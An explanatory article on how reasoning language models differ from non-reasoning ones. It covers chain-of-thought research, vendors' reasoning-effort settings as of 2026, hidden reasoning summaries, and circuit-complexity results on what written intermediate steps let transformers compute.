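# Reasoning and non-reasoning language models: what the distinction means and what reasoning costs in money and time

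## What a reasoning model does that a non-reasoning model does not

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. A non-reasoning model, also called an instruct or chat model, answers directly unless someone asks it to show its steps. The distinction dates from September 2024, when OpenAI released early versions of o1, the first reasoning model. Writing out the reasoning often improves answers in mathematics, programming and science, but it also takes time and costs money because the model has to generate every word of it.

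### Tokens, prediction and training

A language model handles text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. An English token averages about four characters, or three quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Given a stretch of text, the model calculates a probability for every token that might come next. To produce a reply of any length, software repeatedly picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

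The probabilities depend on training, which happens in stages. In pretraining, developers feed the model an enormous quantity of text and adjust its weights (the strengths of the connections inside the network) so that it predicts each next token better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but doesn't reliably answer questions and may follow one with another question. A model is non-reasoning if its training ends with the next stage, instruction tuning, in which developers teach the base model to answer by training it on requests paired with good replies, and often on human judgements of which reply is better.

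Reasoning models usually go through a further round of training called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers set problems whose answers a program can check, such as calculations or code that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and training adjusts the weights so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. In the simplest version, the program checks only the final answer, not the steps leading to it.

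### One problem, answered twice

The greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both, is 21. A model that replies at once must do any calculation inside the network, in one or two runs, without writing down any steps before "21".

Euclid's method, more than two thousand years old, breaks the problem up. Divide the larger number by the smaller and keep the remainder. Then divide the smaller number by that remainder, and go on until nothing is left over:

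- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The last remainder before zero is the answer. A model that writes these lines only has to do one short division at a time. When it starts the second line, 147 is already in the text, and the model takes it as input just as it took 1071 and 462 from the question. The third line uses 21 from the end of the second. To give the answer, the model only has to copy a number. Writing out the steps takes a few dozen tokens instead of one or two.

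Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained small transformers, the design behind most current language models, to give the greatest common divisor of two numbers directly, without intermediate steps. With decimal numbers up to a million, the network got 84.7% of random pairs right, but always answering 1 would score about 61%, because that share of random pairs have no other common divisor. The network could produce only 13 of the divisors from 1 to 100. Its answers depended on the last digits of the two numbers, which show whether both are divisible by 2, 5 or certain products of these, but not whether they are divisible by 3 or 7. For pairs whose greatest common divisor is 21, such as 1071 and 462, it answered 1.

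In a version of the task with numbers written in base 30, increasing the network's size from under 300,000 parameters (adjustable weights) to 714 million raised accuracy only from 93.3% to 93.4%. Changing the training data helped more. When Charton included many more small numbers in the training examples, the decimal network's count rose from 13 divisors to 48. All these networks were trained only on this task, so their failure does not carry over directly to a large chat model. Such a model may well answer 21 immediately for 1071 and 462, if only because the pair is a stock example in accounts of Euclid's method and the answer is probably in its training text.

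### From a prompt to a training method

Researchers had models write intermediate results well before anyone sold a reasoning model. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) credits Nye and colleagues with an early form, "scratchpads", which they used mainly on computer programs. The term "chain of thought" came from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put worked examples, usually eight, before each question. In one question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after seeing examples that gave only answers. When the examples spelled out the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

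Writing out steps before answering improved results only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly.

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) found in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that a model could reason step by step without the worked examples if its answer began with the words "Let's think step by step." Their procedure runs the model twice, which makes it easy to see how the steps are fed back in. The first run produces the working. The second takes the question and the working as input, followed by a phrase that prompts the model for the answer. On GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems, the step-by-step phrase raised an instruction-tuned OpenAI model's score from 10.4% to 40.7% with no retraining. For comparison, Kojima and colleagues list the results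 Wei's group got on Google's much larger PaLM, which scored 56.9% with worked examples and 17.9% without the steps. The step-by-step phrase did not improve results on commonsense questions.

OpenAI trained o1 to reason step by step without needing an instruction in the prompt. *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, by the programmer Simon Willison, describes the new models as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" trick. OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reports that reinforcement learning taught the model to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change approach when one was failing. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics exam, o1 solved 74% of the problems at the first attempt. OpenAI's non-reasoning model GPT-4o solved 12%, or 9.3% according to the announcement's appendix. o1's accuracy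 rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking. The improvement over GPT-4o therefore reflects both the added training and the longer working, and the exam scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

### Do non-reasoning models only reproduce patterns?

A reasoning model produces its working one predicted token at a time, as a non-reasoning model produces its answer, and typically with the same transformer architecture. If predicting tokens rules out reasoning, it does so for both. Non-reasoning models are often described as reproducing statistical patterns of text, and reasoning models as doing something different in kind, but the first description applies to both. *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity* (2025), a paper on checking the programs that run on blockchains, says of language models in general that they continue text from learned patterns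 and "do not reason in the human sense".

A pattern can also be a general rule that works on new inputs. Charton's network applied a real divisibility test, and applied it correctly to pairs that were not in its training data. It could not have memorised the answers, because there were a trillion possible pairs and far too few training examples, but its test was too narrow for the task. Euclid's lines also follow a pattern, in which each line has the same form as the one above and takes two numbers from it. A model that continues this pattern correctly gets the right answer for any pair. Non-reasoning models can write out steps too, as the prompting experiments of 2022 showed.

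A reasoning model differs from a non-reasoning model in its later training and in the number of tokens it generates before committing to an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a riddle that shows why it matters whether the answer or the reasoning comes first. The riddle describes something that is dark as night in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The non-reasoning model answers "sugar cube" and then explains, line by line, why a sugar cube fits. The reasoning model goes through the lines first, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on a coffee bean. The non-reasoning model had already given its answer when it began its explanation, so the explanation could only justify that answer.

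The riddle is a single example, adapted from real responses, and the successful chain of thought contains faulty logic. In it, the model writes that the pencil and the candle "seem to fit well", gives reasons that count against them, and then drops both.

### Four meanings of "reasoning model"

People define "reasoning model" by a kind of training, a setting, something visible in the output, or a product category. These definitions do not always cover the same models.

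In the training sense, a reasoning model is one that has been trained with reinforcement learning, or something similar, to write out long reasoning. By this definition, o1 is a reasoning model even when its reply is short, while the OpenAI model that Kojima and colleagues used is not, however many steps it writes.

Reasoning can also be a mode that a user switches on. *Reasoning*, documentation from Together AI, a company that runs models for software developers, distinguishes between models that always reason, hybrid models with a setting that turns reasoning on or off, and models with adjustable reasoning effort. The "non-reasoning version" of a hybrid model has the same weights, so it has still had the reasoning training. Comparing the two modes therefore measures the effect of the extra tokens but provides little information about the effect of the training.

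A model's behaviour on a question counts as reasoning if it produces thinking tokens, and this may not match the mode it is in. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes in the documentation for its testing software that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models may produce no reasoning tokens on prompts they treat as easy, even at higher effort settings. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, always reasons. Many models put special markers around their working. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* explains that these only show where the working begins and ends, so that software can separate it from the answer or hide it. A model trained without the markers would probably do about as well.

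Finally, the two kinds of model are labelled differently. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide from the period of o3 and o4-mini, contrasted those "reasoning models" with "GPT models" such as GPT-4.1. These names no longer separate the two groups, since OpenAI now recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning work. But labels can still affect how a model is tested. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* limits a model labelled non-reasoning to 16,384 output tokens and normally sets its temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing tokens, to 0. A model labelled reasoning gets as many tokens as its developer allows and a temperature of 0.6, unless the developer recommends another. These different test conditions could account for part of any gap in scores between the two groups.

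### Two disputes

Researchers dispute whether the written steps help produce the answer or merely accompany an answer that the network reaches some other way. Wei and colleagues tried two substitutes. They had models write a row of dots in place of the steps, with as many dots as there were characters in the equation needed, or write the steps after the answer. Both did about as well as answering directly, so in those models the benefit came from meaningful text placed before the answer.

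That experiment is good evidence about prompted steps in 2022, on average, over sets of word problems. In individual cases, the working may have little to do with the answer. Wei and colleagues read 50 workings that had led to correct answers and found that two were wrong and had reached the right number by coincidence. The experiment also doesn't cover models trained by reward to produce workings many times longer. OpenAI argued in 2024 that o1's hidden chain of thought would let people monitor the model, assuming it is "faithful and legible".

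The other dispute is about price. OpenAI's guide for developers says that a response can include anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens of working, which the company bills as output although the user does not see them. Paying for this working seems worthwhile on hard problems. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capability index, finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Some of that difference may reflect where developers have put their effort, and a trend among the best models is a poor guide to whether reasoning will help with a particular question. For word problems that needed only one step, Wei and colleagues found that writing out the working improved results very little or made them worse. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking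 Efficiency in Reasoning Models* includes questions that should need no working, such as the capital of Australia. Every model answered them correctly, but the reasoning models used hundreds of tokens on average.

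## How developers draw the line: model documentation from 2024 to 2026

Developers at first sold reasoning as a separate product. When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, ChatGPT users had to choose between it and GPT-4o in a menu. The new model couldn't yet browse the web or read uploaded files, and OpenAI said GPT-4o would be more capable for many common uses in the near term. Two years later, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell models with a setting for the amount of reasoning, and several of the strongest don't let users turn reasoning off.

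### Separate models

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights for anyone to download, also released its reasoning and non-reasoning models as separate products. The chat model DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 followed a month later. Both started from the same base model, with 671 billion parameters, so they had most of their training in common and differed in the training that came afterwards.

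In December 2024 OpenAI gave developers who used o1 the first control over the amount of thinking, a setting called reasoning effort with the levels low, medium and high. The setting could not turn reasoning off. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for programmers, none of OpenAI's reasoning models before GPT-5.1 accepts the value "none", and nearly all of them use medium effort unless a developer chooses another level.

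### One model with two modes

In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a hybrid model. Developers could turn on "extended thinking" and set a token budget for it. Anthropic argued that people use one brain for both quick replies and long reflection, and that a model should work the same way.

A switch of this kind can work by changing the text that the model continues. One example is Qwen3, a family of hybrid models from April 2025, for which Alibaba published both the weights and the format. Alibaba trained the models on some examples with long reasoning and others with an empty thinking section. To turn thinking off, software begins the reply with an empty, closed thinking section, and the model goes straight to the answer, as in the training examples. Users could also choose a mode by typing a short command in their message.

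Alibaba gave up the combination within three months. In July 2025 it released new versions of its largest Qwen3 model as two separate models, Instruct and Thinking, and said that training them separately would give the best quality in each. Combining two behaviours in one set of weights may therefore lower quality. But the July models also had newer training, so we can't tell from their better scores how much the separation itself helped.

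A few weeks later DeepSeek, another leading developer of open-weight models, did the opposite. Its V3.1, released in August 2025, combined the chat model and the reasoning model in one set of weights with two modes.

### From a switch to a scale

Anthropic kept reasoning and non-reasoning modes in a single model and gradually removed the switch between them. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, lists how 19 Claude models respond to each setting. The oldest of them, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, don't think unless a developer turns thinking on and sets a token budget. With Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, a developer can instead choose adaptive thinking, in which the model decides whether to think and for how long. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject token budgets and accept only adaptive thinking, which is still off until a developer turns it on.

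From Claude 5 onwards, thinking is on by default. Eight of the eleven models in that group reject requests to disable it. One of the eight, Sonnet 5.5, has a setting called "between_tools". With this setting, it doesn't think before it starts to reply, but it still writes short progress updates between calls to tools, such as a search engine or a program that edits files. If the request involves no tools, the reply contains only the answer.

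OpenAI has been less consistent. GPT-5.1 introduced a reasoning setting of "none" and, as Microsoft notes, made it the default, so a model trained to reason did so only when a developer asked. GPT-5.5 returned the default to "medium". OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from that period, still offers "none" for tasks such as voice and classification, where a quick reply matters most, but recommends trying "low" first.

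OpenAI dropped the "none" option from its top model with GPT-6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model's effort levels as low, medium, high, xhigh and max. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Sol accepts "none" but its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, does not. The faster GPT-6.1 Terra still does. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in TrustList's software directory, OpenAI's service also rejects "none" for that model.

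Google has also moved from thinking budgets to thinking levels. In 2025, developers could turn off thinking in Gemini 2.5 Flash by setting its budget to zero tokens. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which became generally available on November 12, 2026, rejects any request that contains a budget, as Firerun's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen Reaches Firebase AI Logic and Rejects Old Settings* (2026) reports from Google's release notes. Firebase AI Logic, Google's service for building AI into apps, offers low, medium and high levels for this model and rejects "minimal". The default is high, whereas the earlier Gemini 3.8 Flash defaulted to medium. Google's main programming interface for Gemini also offers an xhigh level.

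The new model Gemini 4 Carbon also takes a thinking level with each request, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is in AI Gateway* (2026), a notice from ngrok, a company that passes requests on to AI models. In October 2026, Google gave Gemini app users a similar choice by replacing the Extended Thinking option with Low, Medium and High, according to GadgetBond's *Google rolls out three new thinking levels to Gemini* (2026).

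OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, released in August 2025, has three levels of reasoning effort and no "none" setting. Databricks, which hosts the model, lists the levels in its documentation, *query reason models*, as low, medium and high, with medium as the default.

The table gives the position in late 2026 for a developer who wants no thinking at all.

| Model | Can a developer switch thinking off? | Source |
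|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Only the thinking before a reply, at high effort or below | Anthropic |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes, at high effort or below | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | No | TrustList |
| GPT-6 Astra | No, the lowest level is low | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No, the lowest level is low | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes, with "none" | OpenAI |
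| Gemini 4 Hydrogen, in Firebase AI Logic | No, the lowest level is low | Firerun |
| gpt-oss | No, the lowest level is low | Databricks |

Developers still let users turn reasoning off mainly on cheaper and faster models. *Effort*, Anthropic's guide to its effort setting, recommends Haiku 5.5 for work such as classifying or sorting large numbers of requests, where a pause before each answer would add up.

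### When a model with thinking always on doesn't think

A developer who can't disable thinking may still get a reply without any. Under adaptive thinking the model may answer a simple factual question directly, while a multistep mathematics problem or a difficult bug sets off a longer working. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes how the effort level shifts that decision:

- At max and xhigh, Claude always thinks, and at max nothing limits the depth.
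- At high, it almost always thinks.
- At medium, it thinks a moderate amount and may skip thinking for simple queries.
- At low, it thinks as little as possible and skips thinking for simple tasks where speed matters most.

According to Anthropic, when Claude is using tools, it can skip thinking at any effort level on requests that only process a tool's result. "Always on" therefore means that developers can't turn thinking off, though some replies may still contain no thinking tokens.

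The wording of a prompt also affects whether the model thinks before answering. Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding" to encourage thinking, or "Answer directly without deliberating" to suppress it. The first resembles the step-by-step phrase that Kojima and colleagues tested in 2022, although the model it is used on now has been trained in when to think. Anthropic warns that the result can depend on the exact wording and recommends changing the effort level first.

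OpenAI also describes its models as adaptive, meaning that at any one effort level they use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones. They can still reason about a simple question. In one example in OpenAI's guide, a developer asks for the capital of France at low effort, and the response includes a six-word answer and a summary of the model's reasoning that is more than 70 words long.

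Anyone who compares a model with thinking on and off therefore needs to count the thinking tokens for each question. On easy questions, the model may skip thinking even when it is on, which would make the effect of thinking look smaller than it is.

### How a model learns an effort level

Anthropic describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The levels also differ between models. Medium effort on Sonnet 5 gives results comparable to high effort on the older Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic changed the levels again for Sonnet 5.5, so it tells developers to retest when they change models.

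The number of tokens a model uses can rise unevenly from one effort level to the next. The *GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 SVG reasoning-effort comparison* shows what four OpenAI models produced at each level when asked for an image in SVG, a format that describes pictures in code. GPT-6 Astra used 1,906 output tokens at low effort and 12,638 at max, including both the reasoning and the drawing. GPT-5.6 Terra used about 2,300 tokens at both low and medium, only slightly more at high, and 9,776 at xhigh. Each model made only one drawing per level, so some of the variation must be chance.

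The same word also covers several different mechanisms. The simplest is a keyword in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. In gpt-oss, the software adds a line such as "Reasoning: low", and OpenAI trained the model so that its working is longer on average at higher settings. The working can still be long at the low setting, but training has made that less likely.

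Claude's effort setting seems to reach the model in a similar way. A company that runs a model can store the results of processing the start of a conversation and reuse them as long as that text stays exactly the same. Changing Claude's effort level for a whole request makes the stored results unusable because, according to Anthropic, its software writes the effort value into the prompt. Anthropic doesn't explain there how it trained Claude to respond to the value.

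Qwen3 lets the user set a thinking budget, which is a maximum number of thinking tokens. If the model reaches it, the software stops the reasoning, inserts a sentence saying that time is limited and the model must answer now, and closes the thinking section. The model then answers from its reasoning so far. Alibaba reported that it had not trained Qwen3 to do this and that the ability emerged from training on both thinking and non-thinking modes. Unlike a keyword, the cut-off guarantees a maximum length, but it may fall in the middle of a calculation.

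Other developers build the trade-off into the rewards used in training. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained specialist models with different length penalties, which reduce the reward for long reasoning. It then combined the specialists into a single model through distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the outputs of others. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 with a separate token budget for each problem. This allows more tokens for hard problems than for easy ones.

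Inkling, another recent model, replaces the named levels with a continuous effort value linked to a penalty per token. As an invented example, if a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each token subtracts 0.00001, an extra 10,000 tokens lower the reward by 0.1. They are then worth writing only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points. If the penalty is ten times as large, 1,000 extra tokens must bring the same improvement. A model trained under the larger penalty learns to stop sooner. On a question it would get right anyway, any reasoning only lowers the reward, so this kind of training can also teach a model to skip reasoning.

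These differences affect how to read a chart of scores by effort level. At a low budget, Qwen3 may produce only the first part of a long chain of reasoning, whereas a model trained with length penalties has learned to keep its reasoning short at low effort. The two pieces of reasoning may have the same number of tokens and still differ in usefulness.

Developers who need a firm limit use a separate setting that caps the combined length of the reasoning and the answer. If the reasoning uses up the whole allowance, the reply ends before the user sees anything. OpenAI therefore recommends leaving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when starting to experiment with its models.

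### What users see

DeepSeek-R1 showed its reasoning in full, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did at first. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read every token it generates. The large American companies now withhold the original reasoning text of their main commercial models.

OpenAI's service hides the model's reasoning and provides a summary only if a developer requests one. It reports how many tokens the model used. In one example from OpenAI's guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning, so the developer would see about a seventh of the text the model generated.

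Developers using Claude can get a summary of its reasoning, but no setting returns the raw text. Newer models return an empty reasoning field unless the developer requests the summary, which is written by a different model from the one that did the reasoning. Anthropic says it summarises the reasoning to prevent misuse. On several recent models, Anthropic may also refuse requests that try to get Claude to repeat its internal reasoning in the answer.

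Each reply includes an encrypted copy of the model's full reasoning, which the customer stores but cannot read. The customer's software sends the copy back with the next message, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

Anthropic illustrates the format with the greatest common divisor problem from the earlier example. The returned thinking contains three divisions from Euclid's algorithm and the result. Because it is a summary, a reader can't tell whether Claude wrote only those lines or also tried another method or corrected a mistake.

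### Rules of the service and properties of the model

Documentation is strong evidence about what a company sells and which requests it accepts, but much weaker evidence about the model behind the service. Anyone with an account can check which requests the company accepts by sending them and looking for errors.

Claude Opus 5 can answer without thinking at high effort, but Anthropic's servers reject requests to disable thinking at xhigh effort. The weights are presumably the same at both settings, so the rejection reflects Anthropic's rule, and the model could still answer directly. Developers cannot disable thinking directly in Fable 5, but if they require it to start its reply with a tool call, the reply contains no thinking. Anthropic removed this workaround in Fable 5.1. Nobody can enforce such a rule on an open-weight model, because the person running it can always insert an empty thinking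 section and see what the model writes next.

Disabling thinking may make a model's output worse, and not only because the model has less room to work. Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call as plain text, so the tool doesn't run, or leaves internal formatting tags in its answer. Haiku 5.5 can skip a tool call it needs when a developer has also asked for output in a particular data format. These faults suggest that the models have come to depend on a thinking section, though Anthropic doesn't give a cause.

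Anthropic goes further than any of this in explaining why thinking helps. It says Claude tries approaches, checks intermediate results, drops those that fail and uses that work to produce its answer. The last step is a claim about what happens inside the network, and customers can't test it with the settings available to them. A summary written by a second model doesn't help, because it could read just as well if the first model had settled on its answer before it started thinking.

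## Theory: what writing intermediate steps lets a model compute

Mathematical proofs about what transformers can compute suggest why written steps could matter. A transformer performs a fixed number of sequential operations per token, so a calculation that needs more must be spread over several tokens. The proofs concern idealised transformers, and some rest on unproved conjectures.

### A fixed number of layers

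A transformer is a stack of layers. At every position in the text, a layer takes the numbers from the layer below, mixes in information from earlier positions (called attention) and passes new numbers up. A layer can process all positions at the same time, but it has to wait for the layer below to finish. A model with 60 layers therefore does 60 rounds of calculation before it picks the next token, whether the question is 1 + 1 or a page of algebra, though a longer question means more work in each round.

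*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains that each position in a layer reads only what the layer below produced, so information can travel at most as many steps in one pass as the network has layers. The top layer's output cannot return to the bottom layer during that pass.

Writing a token gets around this. In the next pass, the bottom layer reads the new token, so all 60 layers can work on the result. Over 100 tokens, the model can do 6,000 rounds in sequence. But each token carries little information back to the bottom layer, at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Later positions can also read the numbers stored at earlier ones, but layer 30 can read only what layer 29 produced, so this adds no rounds.

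### Tracking five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row and someone swaps two of them at a time. A model can keep track by writing down the order after each swap:

- Start: A B C D E
- Swap places 1 and 2: B A C D E
- Swap places 2 and 3: B C A D E
- Swap places 3 and 5: B C E D A
- Swap places 1 and 4: D C E B A

Each line depends only on the line above and one swap. The job is equally small for the fourth swap and the four-thousandth.

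A model that has to answer in one pass can't write anything down, but it can combine the swaps in pairs, all at the same time, instead of following them one by one. The first two swaps together move the cup in place 1 to place 3 and shift the cups in places 2 and 3 one place to the left. The last two exchange the cups in places 3 and 5, and those in places 1 and 4. Doing the two combined moves in order gives D C E B A again. Reducing 1,000 swaps to a single move takes ten rounds of pairing, and reducing a million takes twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of swaps, while the model's number of layers stays the same.

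The example needs five cups because there are shortcuts for fewer. With two cups, the order depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, so a model can count the swaps instead of following them. More elaborate counting methods work for three and four cups, but nobody knows of one for five. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in a large class called NC¹, so a shortcut for five cups would give a shortcut for every problem in that class.

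Small transformers behave as this analysis predicts on problems of the same type. In *Ceiling of a Task*, models trained from scratch answered correctly at every input length when they wrote out a chain of steps, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain.

### What a single pass can compute

To make "too many steps for one pass" precise, theorists compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that work on bits. The depth of a circuit is the longest path from input to output, so it measures how many operations happen in sequence. Its size is the number of gates. Theorists then group problems into classes by how the necessary resources grow with the length of the input, n. Five classes matter here, each of which contains the one before it:

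- **AC⁰** covers problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs. The size may grow polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of n.
- **TC⁰** also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. These let a circuit count.
- **NC¹** allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of n, as in the pairing method for the cups, but each gate has at most two inputs.
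- **L** covers problems that a computer can solve with very little working memory, enough to keep track of a few positions in the input.
- **P** covers problems that a computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps.

AC⁰ is strictly smaller than TC⁰ because no AC⁰ circuit can take a majority vote, as *Hardness of "Infinite Energy" Puzzles* (2026) notes. Despite their fixed depth, TC⁰ circuits can divide one large integer by another and multiply any number of integers together, according to *Compressed Subsequence Checking is PSPACE-complete* (2026). In principle, one pass could therefore do any single division in Euclid's method, even with very long numbers. But the number of divisions can reach about five times the number of digits in the smaller number, and each division needs the remainder from the one before.

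A transformer with a fixed number of layers resembles a circuit of fixed depth. The class of problems it can solve depends on how precisely it stores numbers. Many proofs assume logarithmic precision, which allows about 20 bits per number for a text of a million tokens, enough to count them. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that essentially all known results put transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. Li and colleagues (2024) proved a tighter limit in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. If the number of bits stays fixed as the text grows, a transformer without a chain of thought can solve only problems in AC⁰.

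So if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, no transformer of fixed depth can track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps in one pass. Adding layers would let a transformer handle more swaps, but some sequences would always be too long.

### What more steps add

The computational power a model gains from writing intermediate steps depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) analyzed this gain for logarithmic, linear and polynomial growth in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*.

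If the number of steps grows logarithmically with input length, an input of 1,000 tokens allows some small multiple of ten steps. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer restricted in this way can't go beyond L. A later result, cited in *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), lowered the limit to TC⁰, or AC⁰ with fixed precision. A logarithmic number of steps therefore doesn't take a transformer past the limits of a single pass, because there are too few possible chains. If each token is one of two symbols, ten tokens can form only 1,024 different chains. A circuit with more gates but still a fixed depth can test all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written.

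With linear growth, the number of steps is proportional to the length of the input, as when a model writes one line for each swap. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can then recognise every regular language. These are the problems that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading the input once. Tracking five cups is one such problem, because they have only 120 possible orders and the machine needs one state for each. With linearly many steps, transformers can recognise only context-sensitive languages, which correspond roughly to the problems a computer can solve with memory proportional to the length of the input.

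Transformers that write polynomially many intermediate steps can solve exactly the problems in P. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) also gives this as the established result for logarithmic precision.

To show that a transformer can solve every problem in P, theorists have it simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. The transformer writes a token for each step of the machine, recording the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and whether it moved left or right. To work out the next step, the transformer needs the symbol now under the machine's head. It adds up the recorded moves to find the head's position, then uses attention to look up what the machine last wrote there. Conversely, a transformer that makes polynomially many passes can't solve anything outside P, because an ordinary computer can calculate each pass in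 polynomial time.

Li and colleagues proved a similar result using circuits instead of Turing machines. A transformer of fixed depth that writes T steps can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. Each new token can be pictured as recording the output of one gate, which later passes read as input for later gates. The circuit may be thousands of gates deep because the model only has to evaluate one gate at a time. The transformer needs only fixed precision, but the list of numbers that represents each token must grow with the logarithm of the input length.

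Li and colleagues also tested transformers on combining permutations, repeatedly squaring a number, and evaluating circuits. Writing intermediate steps greatly improved accuracy, especially for models with few layers, which is consistent with the theory.

Feng and colleagues argued in 2023 that a chain of thought lets transformers do dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by filling in a table of answers to smaller ones. For example, when finding the shortest route through a grid, the shortest way to reach each square depends on the shortest ways to reach its neighbours. If the model writes the table out, it can look up the entries it needs.

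These proofs use transformers that differ from commercial models. The definitions in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) are typical. The model always produces the same next token for the same text, whereas a chatbot usually picks tokens partly at random. Its numbers become more precise as the input and the chain get longer. It also uses "saturated" attention, which divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions and ignores the rest, while attention in real models gives every position some weight.

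### How many steps a problem needs

A proof that linearly many steps are enough doesn't rule out a shorter method. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) began the systematic study of how many steps various problems require. They assumed hard attention, in which each attention operation selects a single position. Their lower bounds match the best known methods up to logarithmic factors.

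To multiply, find a median or determine whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, a transformer of this kind needs a number of steps that grows at least in proportion to the length of the input. To determine whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another, it needs a number of steps that grows at least as fast as the number of links multiplied by the logarithm of the number of points. That is roughly how many binary symbols it takes to write down every link once, since naming one of 256 points, for example, takes eight.

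Multiplication and the odd-or-even problem are both in TC⁰, so the circuit results don't rule out solving them in one pass. But Amiri and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that transformers need written steps for them anyway. Membership in TC⁰ can therefore overstate what a model can do without written steps. In the odd-or-even problem, an attention operation that picks out one position can't count all the 1s at once, and a model that spreads its attention evenly over a long text has to detect the tiny difference that a single 1 makes to the average.

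A model can also get many answers right without solving the problem, as Charton's network did with greatest common divisors. *Ceiling of a Task* therefore defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach. If a chain of thought raises a model's accuracy above that ceiling, no shallow computation could have written the chain, even approximately. Later tokens in such a chain have to depend on earlier ones, and longer inputs require longer sequences of dependent steps.

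### Why filler tokens don't add sequential steps

Wei and colleagues found that a row of dots didn't help a model the way written steps did. Theory gives a reason to expect this on sequential problems. When a model writes the order of the cups, each line gives the model a result it didn't have before. Dots contain no results and are known in advance, so software could place them all after the question and have the model process the whole text in one pass, with the same number of layers as before. As long as the number of dots grows only polynomially, the calculation still fits in TC⁰.

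The dots do give the model more positions at which to calculate in parallel. Suppose the question is whether any three numbers in a list of 100 add up to zero. The list contains 4,950 pairs, so with 4,950 dots after it, a model could assign one pair to each dot and use attention to check whether a third number brings the sum to zero. None of these checks depends on another, so they can all happen in the same few layers. This doesn't work for the cups, because the calculation at the dot for the thousandth swap would depend on the order after the 999th.

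The argument applies only if the filler carries no information. If a model can choose between a dot and a comma, it can store one bit in each choice, and a string of punctuation could record the order of the cups.

### The conjectures behind the limits

Writing steps has one advantage that can be proved without relying on any conjecture. In a single pass over n tokens, the model can compare each token with all the earlier ones, so the total work grows roughly as n². A theorem from 1965 shows that some problems take a computer about n³ steps and can't be solved in close to n². A transformer with enough thinking tokens can solve these problems by simulating the computer's steps, but no transformer of fixed size can solve them in one pass. The thinking tokens help here because they add computation, not because of the order in which it is done.

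Tracking the cups takes a long sequence of steps but very little computation. The claim that one pass can't track them depends on TC⁰ being smaller than NC¹. Theorists generally believe it is but haven't proved it, because they would have to show that no circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve the problem.

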